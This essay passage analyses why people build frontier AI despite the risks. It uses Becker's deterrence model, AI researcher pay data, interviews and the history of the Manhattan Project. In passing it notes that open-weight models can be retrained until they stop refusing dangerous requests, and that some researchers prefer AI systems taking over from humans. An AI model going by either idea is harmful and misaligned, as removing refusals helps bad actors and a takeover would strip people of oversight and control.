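# Prestige, curiosity and national pride as motives for building frontier AI

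## What non-monetary motives are and why they matter to regulators

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies do most of the work of building them and hope to profit from it, and governments back it partly for military reasons. But some of the people involved would do this work, or something like it, without pay, because they want to find out whether something is possible, be the first to do it, or see their country in the lead. A non-monetary motive is a reason to act that would remain even if the act earned no money. Such motives matter to regulators because fines and damages, the most common ways of discouraging dangerous conduct, work by taking money away.

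In the 1990s, a Michigan teenager named David Hahn tried to build a breeder reactor (a nuclear reactor that makes more fuel than it burns) in his mother's potting shed, as part of a project for a Boy Scout merit badge (Harper's Magazine, 1998). He never got it working, but he left the shed dangerously radioactive, possibly endangering the area's 40,000 residents, and the Environmental Protection Agency had to clean up the site. Nobody paid him and he made no profit, so a law confiscating the profits of backyard reactors would not have affected him.

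### Puzzle, ribbon and gold

Economists who study science have names for what moved Hahn. Paula Stephan of Georgia State University and her coauthor Sharon Levin began in the early 1980s by asking whether science is a game for the young. In *How Economics Shapes Science*, Stephan (2012) recalled quickly learning that studying how much scientists produce requires asking what motivates them. Lam (2010), in *What Motivates Academic Scientists to Engage in Research Commercialization*, credits Stephan and Levin's 1992 book with three names for these motives: the puzzle, the ribbon and the gold.

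The puzzle is the pleasure of solving the problem. The ribbon is recognition from other scientists for making a discovery first, which they call priority. The gold is money. Stephan (2012), in *Economics of Science*, says only that scientists are "not uninterested" in it.

Scientists who want prestige have a reason to publish, as Stephan explained in an interview with Anderson (2012). Once a finding is public, anyone can use it without using it up, so its discoverer has little to sell. But credit for finding it first belongs to one person or team, and they have to publish to claim it: "the only way to make it yours is to give it away." Someone motivated only by curiosity could keep the answer private, which makes a large difference when the finding is dangerous.

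Lam also uses psychologists' distinction between intrinsic motives, where the activity is its own reward, and extrinsic motives, where the reward is something separate. By this definition, prestige (the "ribbon") is extrinsic, like money (the "gold"), because other people grant it and can withhold it. They can withhold the pleasure of solving a puzzle only by stopping the work.

When the US National Science Foundation asked scientists to score the features of a job, Stephan reports, they scored challenge highest. They also chronically dispute who was first to a discovery, and they move for better pay where pay varies. Surveys probably understate the desire for money, because admitting to it is unflattering. Lam's evidence is harder to dismiss because it comes from scientists engaged in commerce, among whom that desire should be easiest to find. Lam interviewed 36 scientists and surveyed 735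 at five British research universities. Most used commercial work to get resources and reputation for their research, many enjoyed the intellectual challenge, and a much smaller share cared about personal gain. Those most comfortable in business wanted both the money and the challenge. Behaviour in at least one labour market also suggests that scientists value more than money. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, found that firms which let postdoctoral biologists publish paid them about 25% less.

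Two further motives, belief in a mission and national pride, do not fit neatly under the three names. Belief in a mission is the conviction that the work will do the world good. According to Stephan, the value that American life scientists place on contributing to society predicts better than anything else which of them will take out patents. A one-standard-deviation rise in that value is associated with almost 50% more expected patents, though she finds nothing similar in other fields. National pride is prestige on the scale of a state. Citizens can enjoy it without doing any of the work, and officials can spend public money to get it.

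One quick way to distinguish these motives is by how people would react if a rival built frontier AI first. Someone committed to a mission, such as curing a disease or producing clean energy, should be glad that the world has what they wanted. Someone motivated by national pride would be glad if the rival were a compatriot. Someone seeking prestige would have lost nearly everything they wanted, while someone driven by curiosity would have lost very little and might keep working to understand how the system works. Real people's reactions are seldom this clear. Keep the Future Human, an essay opposing the race to superhuman AI, argues that each competitor is counting on being the best holder of the resulting power. Someone who thinks that way will take a rival's success badly, however sincerely they believe in their mission.

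### A rule for going ahead

A simple rule for when people take a forbidden or risky step derives from the work of the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the time on something else. Let Y be the income from the offence, f the punishment and p the chance of conviction. A risk-neutral person, who judges a gamble only by its average payoff, expects Y − pf and commits the offence if that exceeds the expected gain from the alternative. Becker defined Y as "monetary plus psychic" income, which can include the satisfaction of curiosity, and he converted every punishment, including prison, into its monetary equivalent.

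For the question of who responds to fines it helps to undo that conversion and keep money apart from everything else. Take the alternative to be worth nothing. An actor then goes ahead when

aM + P + K > q(aF + L)

The left side contains the gains, where M is money, P is prestige and K is satisfied curiosity. On the right, q is the chance of punishment, F is the fine and L is the loss of liberty or standing. The weight the actor puts on money, a, converts dollars into the same units of personal satisfaction as the other terms. Someone who believes in a mission would add a term on the left for the good they expect to do, which behaves like P and K because it isn't multiplied by a. A state seeking prestige has a large P, but few, if any, bodies could fine it.

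Now let a fall to zero. The term aM disappears, aF disappears with it, and the rule shrinks to

P + K > qL

Neither a bonus nor a fine can sway someone who builds frontier AI for prestige or out of curiosity and doesn't care about money. Regulators can deter such a person only by threatening their freedom or reputation.

Hardly anyone has an a of exactly zero, so the cases in between matter more. Solving the rule for F gives the smallest fine that stops the actor:

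F = M/q + (P + K − qL)/(qa)

The first part takes back the money gained, scaled up to allow for the chance of getting away with it. The second part has to outweigh whatever prestige and curiosity the threat of L has not already outweighed. It is divided by a, the weight on money, so halving a doubles it. In theory some fine is always large enough, but nobody can pay more than they own, so *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) treats a person's wealth as the largest possible fine. *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (Shavell, 1985) bases the case for penalties such as prison on the possibility that the fine needed to deter someone will exceed everything they have.

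L also includes some monetary losses. Becker measured the cost of a prison term as lost earnings plus the value the prisoner places on freedom and consumption. The lost earnings matter less as a falls, but the loss of freedom matters just as much, and a curious prisoner also loses access to the laboratory. Loss of standing can be a penalty even without prison. Fluet and Mungan model cases in which the best punishment is symbolic and the authorities spend money on detection only because exposure affects a person's reputation. That threat should most strongly deter people who work for prestige, since they have the most standing to lose, while an amateur working alone has very little.

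The rule treats doubling q as equivalent to doubling the punishment. Becker noted a widespread view, with some support from American crime data, that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. In his theory, this means that they like risk. No one knows whether people who build AI respond the same way. If they do, increasing the chance of detection would deter them more than increasing the penalty by the same proportion.

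### Three kinds of indifference

Someone who complains that an inventor or a laboratory is "indifferent to incentives" may mean that the actor does not care about money, which corresponds to a low a in the rule. They may also mean that the actor is out of reach of penalties, which is a different condition and can be true of a greedy actor.

Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages or fine that a court could impose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who may have to pay $100,000 for an accident. That person treats the $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because they have no more than that to lose. Big organisations can be in the same position. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because its owners can lose no more than the $100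 million. In the rule, F stops growing once it reaches the actor's assets. When an actor is out of reach because it is anonymous or abroad, q is close to zero, and the threat of prison weakens along with the fine.

When the threat of a fine doesn't change a laboratory's behaviour, an observer cannot tell whether its staff care only about science or whether its possible damages far exceed its assets. The distinction matters because a laboratory that couldn't cover the damages still responds to money, so a regulator can pay it to behave well. The regulator can also penalise the dangerous act without waiting for harm, an approach Shavell (2003) illustrates in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*. Suppose an act brings its doer a benefit of 50 and has a one-in-ten chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty imposed only if harm occurs deters nobody with less than 500 to lose,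 whereas a certain penalty for the act itself deters anyone who has 50.

Those measures do little to deter a rich person who does not care about losing money. The regulator has to threaten that person's liberty or standing, or prevent the act. Shavell favours prevention wherever sanctions work badly. If polluters of a reservoir are hard to catch, for example, the state can fence it off. The closest equivalent in AI is input control, which means limiting access to what the work needs, such as chips, funds, materials or facilities. Prevention works whatever the person's motive, and even if they are judgment-proof. But it also stops people who mean no harm, so it suits cases where the state can tell in advance which kind of act is dangerous.

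Finally, the complaint may mean that an actor is indifferent to every consequence, including prison and disgrace. Such people are surely rare, and only physical prevention would stop them. Curiosity, prestige and pride do not make people indifferent in this way, because someone who wants credit responds to credit. Stephan told Anderson that scientists responded when countries began to reward papers in top journals between 2000 and 2009. Cash bonuses were a poor incentive, because they led scientists to send many more papers to the journal *Science* without getting more of them published. Where the reward was a salary rise or promotion, scientists both submitted and published more.

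### Why harm to outsiders is missing

The rule counts only what the actor gains and loses, so it leaves out the potential harm to Hahn's 40,000 neighbours. Becker grouped crime with pollution because both harm people other than the actor. Many builders do care about strangers, and the rule could include a term for that, but a regulator would be unwise to count on it. An actor who cares about strangers still relies on their own estimate of the danger, and people who badly want to see an experiment run are not the best judges of its risks.

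The usual remedy is to make the fine reflect the harm. Polinsky and Shavell set the fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection. If the harm is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 25%, the fine is $4,000 and the expected fine is $1,000, so people go ahead only when their gain exceeds the harm they cause. If H is the harm, substituting F = H/q into the rule turns the term qaF into aH. Harm to outsiders now counts in the decision, but only in proportion to a, the weight the actor puts on money. If a is close to zero, the harm barely counts, even if the regulator has measured it exactly.

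An economist could reply that nothing has gone wrong, because someone who would give up any sum to satisfy their curiosity gains so much in money terms that the experiment's total benefits may well exceed its harms. That reply depends on willingness to pay being a fair measure between people who value money very differently, which is doubtful, and on society counting the thrill of a dangerous experiment as a benefit. Polinsky and Shavell count offenders' gains, but they add that leaving them out would make more acts undesirable and the best sanctions higher.

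### Frontier AI and open-weight models

AI involves more outsiders than a Michigan suburb does, and much depends on how a developer releases a model. A modern AI model consists mostly of a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a program uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets these numbers automatically, adjusting them step by step until the outputs improve. Training a frontier model takes so many specialised chips and so much electricity that few organisations can afford it, but running the finished model takes far less of both.

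Many developers keep a model's weights (its trained parameters) on their own computers and sell access, which lets them watch for misuse and cut off a customer. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. The developer cannot recall the copies, and users can retrain a model that refuses dangerous requests until it stops refusing. Releasing an open-weight model earns prestige immediately but often little money. Any harm comes later and is caused by other people, so the developer is less likely to be penalized for it.

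Curiosity alone does not explain why frontier AI is being built. According to Keep the Future Human, curiosity largely drove the field until about five years before the essay appeared. Then some of the world's largest companies took over, and researchers were "no longer in charge of the process". The essay says the companies are pursuing trillions of dollars a year from replacing human labour. It also says that states talk of economic and scientific leadership, while their military leaders worry about who will get the technology first. This is an advocate's interpretation of other people's motives, but profit and security are serious alternatives to any explanation based on pride or curiosity.

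The motives also mix within one person. *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how Steinberger, after 13 years on a company that formatted PDFs, built the prototype of OpenClaw in an hour out of annoyance. OpenClaw is an AI agent, a program that uses AI models to carry out tasks on its own, and is not itself a frontier model. Gizmodo reported that running it cost him $10,000 to $20,000 a month, so he was losing money on it. Steinberger wrote that his aim had been "to have fun and inspire people", and that turning OpenClaw into a huge company was "not really exciting for me". He added that an agent fit for everyone would need more thought about safety, as well as the latest models and research. To get it to everyone fastest, he joined OpenAI, one of the companies that build frontier models. Money seems to have mattered little to him as a reward, perhaps because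 he had already built one company, but his next project needed models and research that only a rich laboratory could supply.

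## What AI researchers accept, refuse and say about pay

When someone turns down the better-paid of two jobs because the other is more interesting, the difference in pay is the least that the extra interest is worth to them. Economists call this difference a compensating differential. If it is $15,000 a year, then under the rule for going ahead, the extra prestige and satisfied curiosity must be worth at least 15,000a to that person, where a is the weight they put on money. Such a choice has a big advantage over an interview as evidence of motive, because people can claim not to care about money without giving any up.

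### The price of publishing

Stern found that biologists got about 25% less from firms that let them publish. He compared the offers that different employers made to the same person, because firms that allow publishing tend to employ the ablest scientists, who can command high pay anywhere. Comparing the pay of different scientists would therefore hide the discount.

In 1998 and 1999 Stern surveyed 107 biologists who were looking for permanent research jobs. Of these, 66 had at least two research offers, making 166 offers in all, with an average salary of a little over $60,000. Enough detail survived on 123 offers to fit the equation

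ln(w_ij) = θ_i + βS_ij + ε_ij

Here w_ij is the salary that employer j offered to person i, S_ij is 1 if the job allowed publishing and 0 if it did not, and ε_ij is what the rest of the equation does not explain. The term θ_i is a fixed effect, a separate number for each person. It accounts for everything that makes that person expensive to hire, including talent, so β reflects only differences between offers to the same person. Without the fixed effects, β was 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With them, it was −0.27, meaning that jobs that allowed publishing offered salaries about a quarter lower.

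Firms that let staff publish may also hear of outside discoveries sooner, and may pass some of that gain on to staff as higher pay. If so, the biologists valued publishing at more than the measured pay discount.

Permission to publish mostly brings credit, so this is better evidence for prestige than for curiosity. The evidence on curiosity is weaker. Only 16 of the 53 biologists who ranked their offers ranked the best-paid job highest for freedom to choose projects. Employers who let people continue their earlier research also offered lower pay, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Stern allowed for the type of employer.

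The 25% figure also needs some caution. More than 90% of the offers allowed publishing, so the estimate depends on perhaps a dozen jobs that did not. When Stern left out academic offers, the discount shrank and became only marginally significant. Stern allowed for promotion prospects and stock options, but some of the discount may still be an investment, because a good publication record can earn a scientist more at the next employer.

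### More pay and more chips

AI researchers seem to have gone the other way. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked published papers to US Census Bureau employment records to follow 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. After adjusting for inflation, the top 1% in industry earned $595,000 a year in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, while the top 1% at universities went from $301,000 to only $392,000. The gap grew about fivefold, to roughly $1.5 million, not counting stock options the researchers had not yet exercised.

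Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left a university for industry with similar people who moved between universities. This comparison is fairer than one with people who stayed put, because both groups were willing to change jobs. Three years later, those in industry published 64% fewer papers a year than the university movers, obtained 530% more patents (from a low base) and earned 63% more. Among scientists in general, the same move raised earnings by 23%.

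On a quick reading, biologists gave up money to publish, and AI researchers gave up publishing for money. But a large company offers an AI researcher more than money. It has the chips and data that the most ambitious experiments need, at a cost that, as Akcigit and colleagues note, few universities can match. Someone who cared nothing for money would still have a reason to go. In the notation of the rule, a move is worth making when

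aΔM + ΔP + ΔK > 0

where Δ means the change that the move brings. If pay and the chance to satisfy curiosity both rise, this can hold whether a is large or zero, so watching people move does not reveal which it is. Publishing less might reduce their prestige, but a researcher can also win admiration for a famous model.

The timing also fits both explanations. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Transformer models kept improving as developers added data and computing power. Afterwards, the share of young university researchers leaving each year for large, long-established firms, which had the most chips and the most money, rose from 2.6% to 3.8%. The share leaving for other firms stayed at 2.6%.

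A study like Stern's could separate the two if it looked at AI researchers choosing between a job with more chips and one with more pay. Akcigit and colleagues had data on the jobs people took, but not on the ones they turned down.

Interviews from before the largest pay offers give some support to the explanation that puts less weight on money. In *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), researchers in both industry and universities gave freedom and choice as the main reasons for working where they did. Those in industry were glad they no longer had to seek grants. One said that commercial interests influenced their research less than the academic pressure "to produce the next paper" had. Another was returning to a university because their company had begun to focus on outside clients.

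### Refusing Meta's offers

The Census Bureau's pay figures end in 2021, so they don't include the unusually large offers reported in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the median research scientist at Meta earned around $400,000 by July 2025, and the company had reportedly hired Ruoming Pang, Apple's head of foundation models, for more than $200 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered many of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, although according to other reports these may not have been signing bonuses.

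That summer Meta also approached staff at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up Mira Murati founded after leaving her post as OpenAI's chief technology officer. They reportedly turned down packages worth from $200 million to more than $1 billion (TechRepublic, *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed*, 2025). Outlook Business' *Mira Murati’s AI Start-Up TML's Researchers Reject Meta’s $1 Billion Job Offer* attributes their refusals to doubts about the leadership and vision of Meta's new laboratory and to a wish for autonomy in research.

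The people who stayed at the start-up may have put the work before the money, but staying could also have made them rich. The start-up was valued at $12 billion, and a founder with a 5% stake in a company worth that much would own $600 million on paper.

Not all the refusals lasted. The best known came from Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, whose offer from Meta the Wall Street Journal put at up to $1.5 billion over six years if every bonus and share paid out in full. Meta called the figure "inaccurate and ridiculous". According to TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*, he joined Meta a few months after refusing, for an undisclosed sum. He left in September 2026, reportedly for Anthropic. The technology writer M.G. Siegler recounts that almost a decade earlier, Greg Brockman of OpenAI had tried to hire Tulloch away from Meta, then called Facebook, and that by Brockman's account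 Tulloch stayed for the money.

His colleagues also moved to other companies. Several key employees returned to OpenAI in January 2026, according to Kahn and Goldman (2026), *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*. By September, two of the other founders had also left OpenAI, Barret Zoph for Google and Luke Metz for Meta, according to Calcalist's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit*. So people did not stay at Thinking Machines in 2025 out of a lasting refusal to work for big companies.

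Lower down the pay scale, The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes three Meta engineers who had offers from Anthropic. Meta offered each of them more than $1 million in shares over four years to stay. Two refused. The third accepted, then left for Anthropic a month later and forfeited the shares. TNW reports that Anthropic pays the highest salaries in the industry, so its offers may have been no lower than Meta's, and the engineers' choices are not good evidence of a non-monetary motive.

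The motives of people who leave the industry are easier to interpret. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and later started a nonprofit. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Both were willing to lose the money because they thought the work was dangerous. Their cases are evidence that conscience can outweigh pay, but they don't show whether curiosity or prestige can. Such departures also change who remains, since the people most troubled by the work are the most likely to leave.

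Refusals by very rich people are harder to interpret, because an extra dollar usually matters less to someone who already has millions. Indifference to money therefore isn't a fixed trait. A researcher with $100 million might turn down another $100 million and still have cared a great deal about money as a student. If so, the pay boom is making leading researchers harder to influence with money, and a personal fine would have to grow with their wealth to keep its effect.

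### What they say themselves

Jasmine Sun, a writer who documents San Francisco's AI culture, has been holding hour-long, off-the-record interviews with researchers at the frontier laboratories about their hopes and fears. Many expected mass job losses within a few years, and it was not unusual for them to put the chance of AI killing everyone at around 10%. So she asked why they were building it, and in June 2026 she described their answers to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast.

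The most common answer was that AI would make the world far better, with cures for all diseases, cheap goods and no need for demeaning work. Another was that somebody would build it anyway, so withdrawing would achieve nothing. Some added that they could make the technology safer by taking part. Many also wanted a financial stake before AI made their labour worthless. A much smaller group, some of them influential, either did not mind whether humans stayed in charge or preferred that AI systems take over. One man told Sun that he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in 1,000 years than in what would happen to humans next year.

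People who want a stake in frontier AI may be motivated by fear as well as greed. Sun attributes much of the flow of talent into a few laboratories to a belief that people without shares in frontier AI, and their children, will end up in a "permanent underclass". She says this is partly a joke, but she has met many young workers who chose their jobs because of it. A friend at Berkeley told her that about half of the PhD students in the friend's cohort were graduating early to join AI laboratories. Such a fear raises *a* in the rule, because someone who expects one last chance to earn money will care about it more, and will probably also respond more to the threat of losing it.

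Curiosity and personal credit are almost missing from these answers, which is surprising if these motives matter as much as the study of scientists suggests. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023, does put curiosity first for researchers. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026), a March 2026 update of an August 2025 article, he says that short-term profits drive the research "for the owners of the companies", while researchers work on whatever makes them curious. He says they have "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognise things in images, and don't begin by asking what will become of humanity.

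Sun's interviewees talked a great deal about humanity. This may be because the field has changed, since an earlier generation of researchers worked on recognising images and today's laboratories recruit people with talk of transforming the world. It may also be because Sun asked people to explain themselves after they had told her how dangerous the work might be, and curing disease is a much better justification than curiosity for a 10% chance of killing everyone. Her interviews are probably a good guide to how researchers justify the work, but a less reliable one to what motivates them.

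Sun says "doomer" has become the lowest-status label among the start-up founders and investors around the laboratories, and that it has become fashionable there to build something that sounds reckless. She thinks this steers impressionable young people away from working on safety. She finds this less true inside the laboratories, partly because admired figures like Hinton take the dangers seriously.

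In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) proposes a different motive for the people who run the laboratories. He thinks they want power, in the sense of being able to achieve their ends before their rivals do. Drawing on a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, he describes a rivalry between Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Altman and Elon Musk, each of whom believes that the others "cannot be trusted" with extremely powerful AI. In Cowen's view, each sincerely thinks that the world would be better off if his company won. He calls it "too cynical" to suppose that they want only money, since each already has plenty.

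Cowen suggests judging any theory about the leaders of AI companies by what they spend on computing power, which keeps rising while they talk about a pause. Spending is a good test of whether they are about to stop, but we can't infer much about their motives from it, because a company seeking profit would buy the same chips as one seeking power.

### Surveys and the problem of flattering answers

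There are few good surveys of AI researchers' motives. *Optimists at Heart* (2022) surveyed researchers who work on AI for games, using the puzzle, ribbon and gold scheme. To avoid suggesting answers, it had them describe in their own words why they had written a recent paper before it mentioned any particular motive. It reports a great deal of personal passion in the field, which researchers never mention in their papers. But the result does not transfer easily to frontier AI, because building an AI that plays or designs games differs greatly in danger and pay from training a frontier model.

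*What is Work For?* (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Of those with jobs, a third valued their work mainly for its own sake, a little over a quarter for the money, nearly a quarter for its social side and 17% for status. An AI researcher who says money is not their main motive is therefore answering as most workers do, and the answer should not count as a sign of unusual scientific devotion.

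In the same survey, most people said they would leave their job if guaranteed their current salary without it. A fifth said they would stay even if guaranteed 120% of their salary. Those who would leave may have been sincere about enjoying the work, since free time is also attractive. But their answers suggest that a sincere motive can still be too weak to keep someone in a job.

What people say and what they do are therefore both weak evidence of their motives, but for different reasons. People have reason to make their motives sound better than they are, and those who run companies have more reason than most. Sun thinks an executive who cares little about safety might pretend to care because the best researchers do. Behaviour is harder to fake, but in AI the best-paid job is often also the most interesting and the most prestigious, so a person's choice of job seldom shows which of these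 they wanted.

### The case for profit

Profit could explain most of what happens at the frontier even if every researcher there were telling the truth about their motives. Training a frontier model costs far more than any researcher could pay, so the people who fund it decide what gets built, and researchers follow their curiosity among the problems those people are willing to fund. Hinton's distinction between owners and researchers supports this view, since a scientist who loves a problem can still be working on it because it makes money for someone else.

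On this view, the leaders' warnings are also commercially useful. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that the big American companies fear rivals, and would love to stop competing with each other and be protected from China. Alexander replies that many of the leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies to protect. Amodei was already debating the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in 2013, when he did not work in technology. That is strong evidence that he means it, but profit may still influence his company now, because a sincere person can run a business that has to earn money.

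Alexander also repeats a story in which money and winning are hard to tell apart. In 2017 Page Hedley, then OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled to the New Yorker that Brockman kept returning to the questions "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

Profit probably best explains the scale and direction of the work. It explains less well why people who are already rich keep going, or how researchers choose between several laboratories that would all make them wealthy. If Cowen is right about the leaders, they still need money to buy chips even when they no longer want it for themselves. A fine could then slow down a founder whose a is zero, but only if it was big enough to cut into the computing budget and investors were unwilling to make up the difference.

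## How curiosity carries dangerous work forward

A researcher's choice of job rarely shows whether curiosity or pay drove it, but psychologists can isolate curiosity with experiments in which the only reward is an answer and getting it involves some discomfort. Hsee and Ruan (2016) ran four such experiments in *The Pandora Effect* and concluded that people will expose themselves to unpleasant things, even electric shocks, for no apparent benefit except an end to uncertainty.

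### Pens, shocks and magic tricks

In the first experiment, according to Neuroscience News' *Does Curiosity Lead Us To Seek Unpleasant or Painful Outcomes?*, 54 students waited for what they thought was the real study. The experimenters told them they could pass the time by clicking some pens on the table. Some pens contained batteries and gave a shock. Half the students knew which ones, because the five that gave a shock had red stickers and the five that didn't had green ones. The other half had ten pens with yellow stickers and knew only that some of them had batteries. The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* reports that the students with yellow pens clicked about five on average, noticeably more than those who knew what each pen would do.

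Both groups had the same dull wait, so boredom cannot explain the difference. A taste for shocks cannot explain it either, because the red pens were certain to give one. Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* describes a version in which students had pens of all three colours in front of them and clicked more of the uncertain ones. The shocks were about 60 volts.

Students clicked fewer pens, and felt happier, when they first had to predict how they would feel about their choice (Medical Xpress, 2016). So some of the clicking came from not thinking about the consequences. Hsee and Ruan write that curious people "do not always perform consequentialist cost-benefit analyses". If that is right, a curious person may never make the comparison of gains and penalties that the rule for going ahead describes. Raising the penalty won't deter someone who hasn't thought about penalties,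 though a reminder of them might.

Not everyone who chooses to give themselves an electric shock does so out of curiosity. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* describes people left alone to think with a device they could use to give themselves several kinds of shock. Many said afterwards that they had wondered what the shocks felt like, and fewer people used the device if they had been able to try every shock beforehand. Both findings are consistent with curiosity. But a small fraction gave themselves hundreds of shocks, perhaps to test how much they could stand.

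In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) tested whether people would risk an electric shock to satisfy their curiosity. Their 32 volunteers watched videos of magic tricks and rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to know the secret. After each video, a wheel of fortune showed a chance of losing between 16.7% and 83.3%, and the volunteer chose whether to gamble. Winning earned a token that might let them see how the trick worked, while losing earned one that might lengthen a shock at the end of the session. The researchers had set the shock beforehand at a level each person found uncomfortable but not painful. They kept the electrodes attached throughout but gave no shocks when the session ended.

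Volunteers refused more gambles as the risk of a shock rose, but at any given risk they accepted more when they were more curious. In other rounds, the same volunteers, who had not eaten for at least two hours, gambled for food. Wanting a snack affected their choices in much the same way as wanting an answer. Lau and colleagues then scanned the brains of 61 more people, giving about half of them trivia questions instead of tricks. For both food and answers, the striatum, a deep brain region that helps process rewards, was more active when people accepted a gamble.

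Curiosity did not seem to make people underestimate the danger. The researchers had another 29 volunteers estimate their chances before deciding, and the estimates followed the wheel and barely changed with curiosity. For the magic tricks, the data favoured a model without curiosity over one that included it by about 175 to 1. These volunteers saw the risk correctly and took it anyway. In the rule, curiosity increased K, the value of a satisfied question, without distorting the odds. But the wheel displayed the odds, and nobody can do that for an experiment that has never been run. A scientist has to estimate the danger, which leaves much more room for the wish to go ahead to influence the estimate.

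Risking a shock in these experiments is very different from risking other people's lives. The shocks were brief and mild, and the person who chose to risk them was also the one who would get the answer. People living near a dangerous experiment bear the risk without getting the answer, and they usually can't refuse. People may well be more careful with strangers' safety than with their own, but neither team tested that. The experiments do show that people will risk a shock for an answer they have no use for, and that they sometimes don't think about the consequences unless someone makes them.

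### The bomb after Germany gave up

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, began because physicists feared that Germany would build one first, with curiosity playing little part. Some physicists had already begun to keep their results secret in 1939 and 1940. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the project with a British team, wanted a bomb to deter Hitler from using one.

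Forty years later, in an essay that the US National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reproduces as *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat described how that reason disappeared. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner at Los Alamos, where the bomb was being designed, that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. The physicist Niels Bohr also told him that he feared a nuclear arms race between East and West, but Rotblat still stayed on.

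Rotblat told a writer for The New York Review of Books that he decided to leave because of news from an American intelligence mission called Alsos. Late in 1944 its members entered Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain. Security officers had compiled a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He easily refuted it, but they still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

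Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for moral reasons, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*. The others kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The physicists tested a bomb at Alamogordo, New Mexico, in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

Rotblat asked why colleagues who had also joined because of Germany did not leave too. He recalled that the reason they gave him most often, in conversations before and long after his departure, was "pure and simple scientific curiosity". They wanted to know whether the calculations were right, and felt they should wait until after the test to join the debate about using the bomb. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off that debate until peace came. A third group agreed that the work should have stopped but feared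 for their careers.

These reasons are Rotblat's recollection of other people's motives, and he had more reason than most to think poorly of their decision to stay. *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009) gives the same reasons, but as Rotblat's own answers, so the biography does not corroborate them. Rotblat said the scientists who gave these reasons were a minority with "a social conscience". He thought most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. On his account, curiosity mainly explains why people with doubts stayed.

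### What Oppenheimer was talking about

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, gave the best-known description of this kind of postponement. "When you see something that is technically sweet," he said, "you go ahead and do it" and leave the argument over its use until you have succeeded. He was explaining his record on the hydrogen bomb at a hearing about his security clearance on 13 April 1954, though writers often quote the remark as a confession about Hiroshima. Polenberg (2002) reprints the transcript in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*.

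After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked a committee under Oppenheimer whether the country should put its resources into a hydrogen bomb. According to an online history also titled *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the committee advised against a crash programme on technical, strategic, political and moral grounds. In January 1950, President Truman ordered the work to continue anyway. The committee's advice counted against Oppenheimer at the hearing four years later. In the extracts printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, a lawyer presses him about a statement he had signed, which said that a super bomb "should never be produced".

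The design available in 1949 was poor, but by early 1951 physicists had a much better one. Oppenheimer told the hearing he could hardly imagine the committee writing in the same tone if it had known of that design. He said it had been the same with the atomic bomb, which he did not think anybody had opposed making.

Oppenheimer told his 1954 security hearing that the 1949 hydrogen bomb program made little technical sense, but that the 1951 program was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that." This explanation suited him, because the hearing was treating his opposition as suspicious, and a technical objection sounded more innocent than a moral one. If he meant it, though, the remark is more troubling than a confession about Hiroshima would be. A hydrogen bomb could kill as many people in 1951 as in 1949, so the moral grounds for refusing to build it had not changed when the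 design improved. That suggests scientists find it easiest to hold back while nobody knows how to build something, and much harder once somebody has a good idea.

### Why the moral question waits

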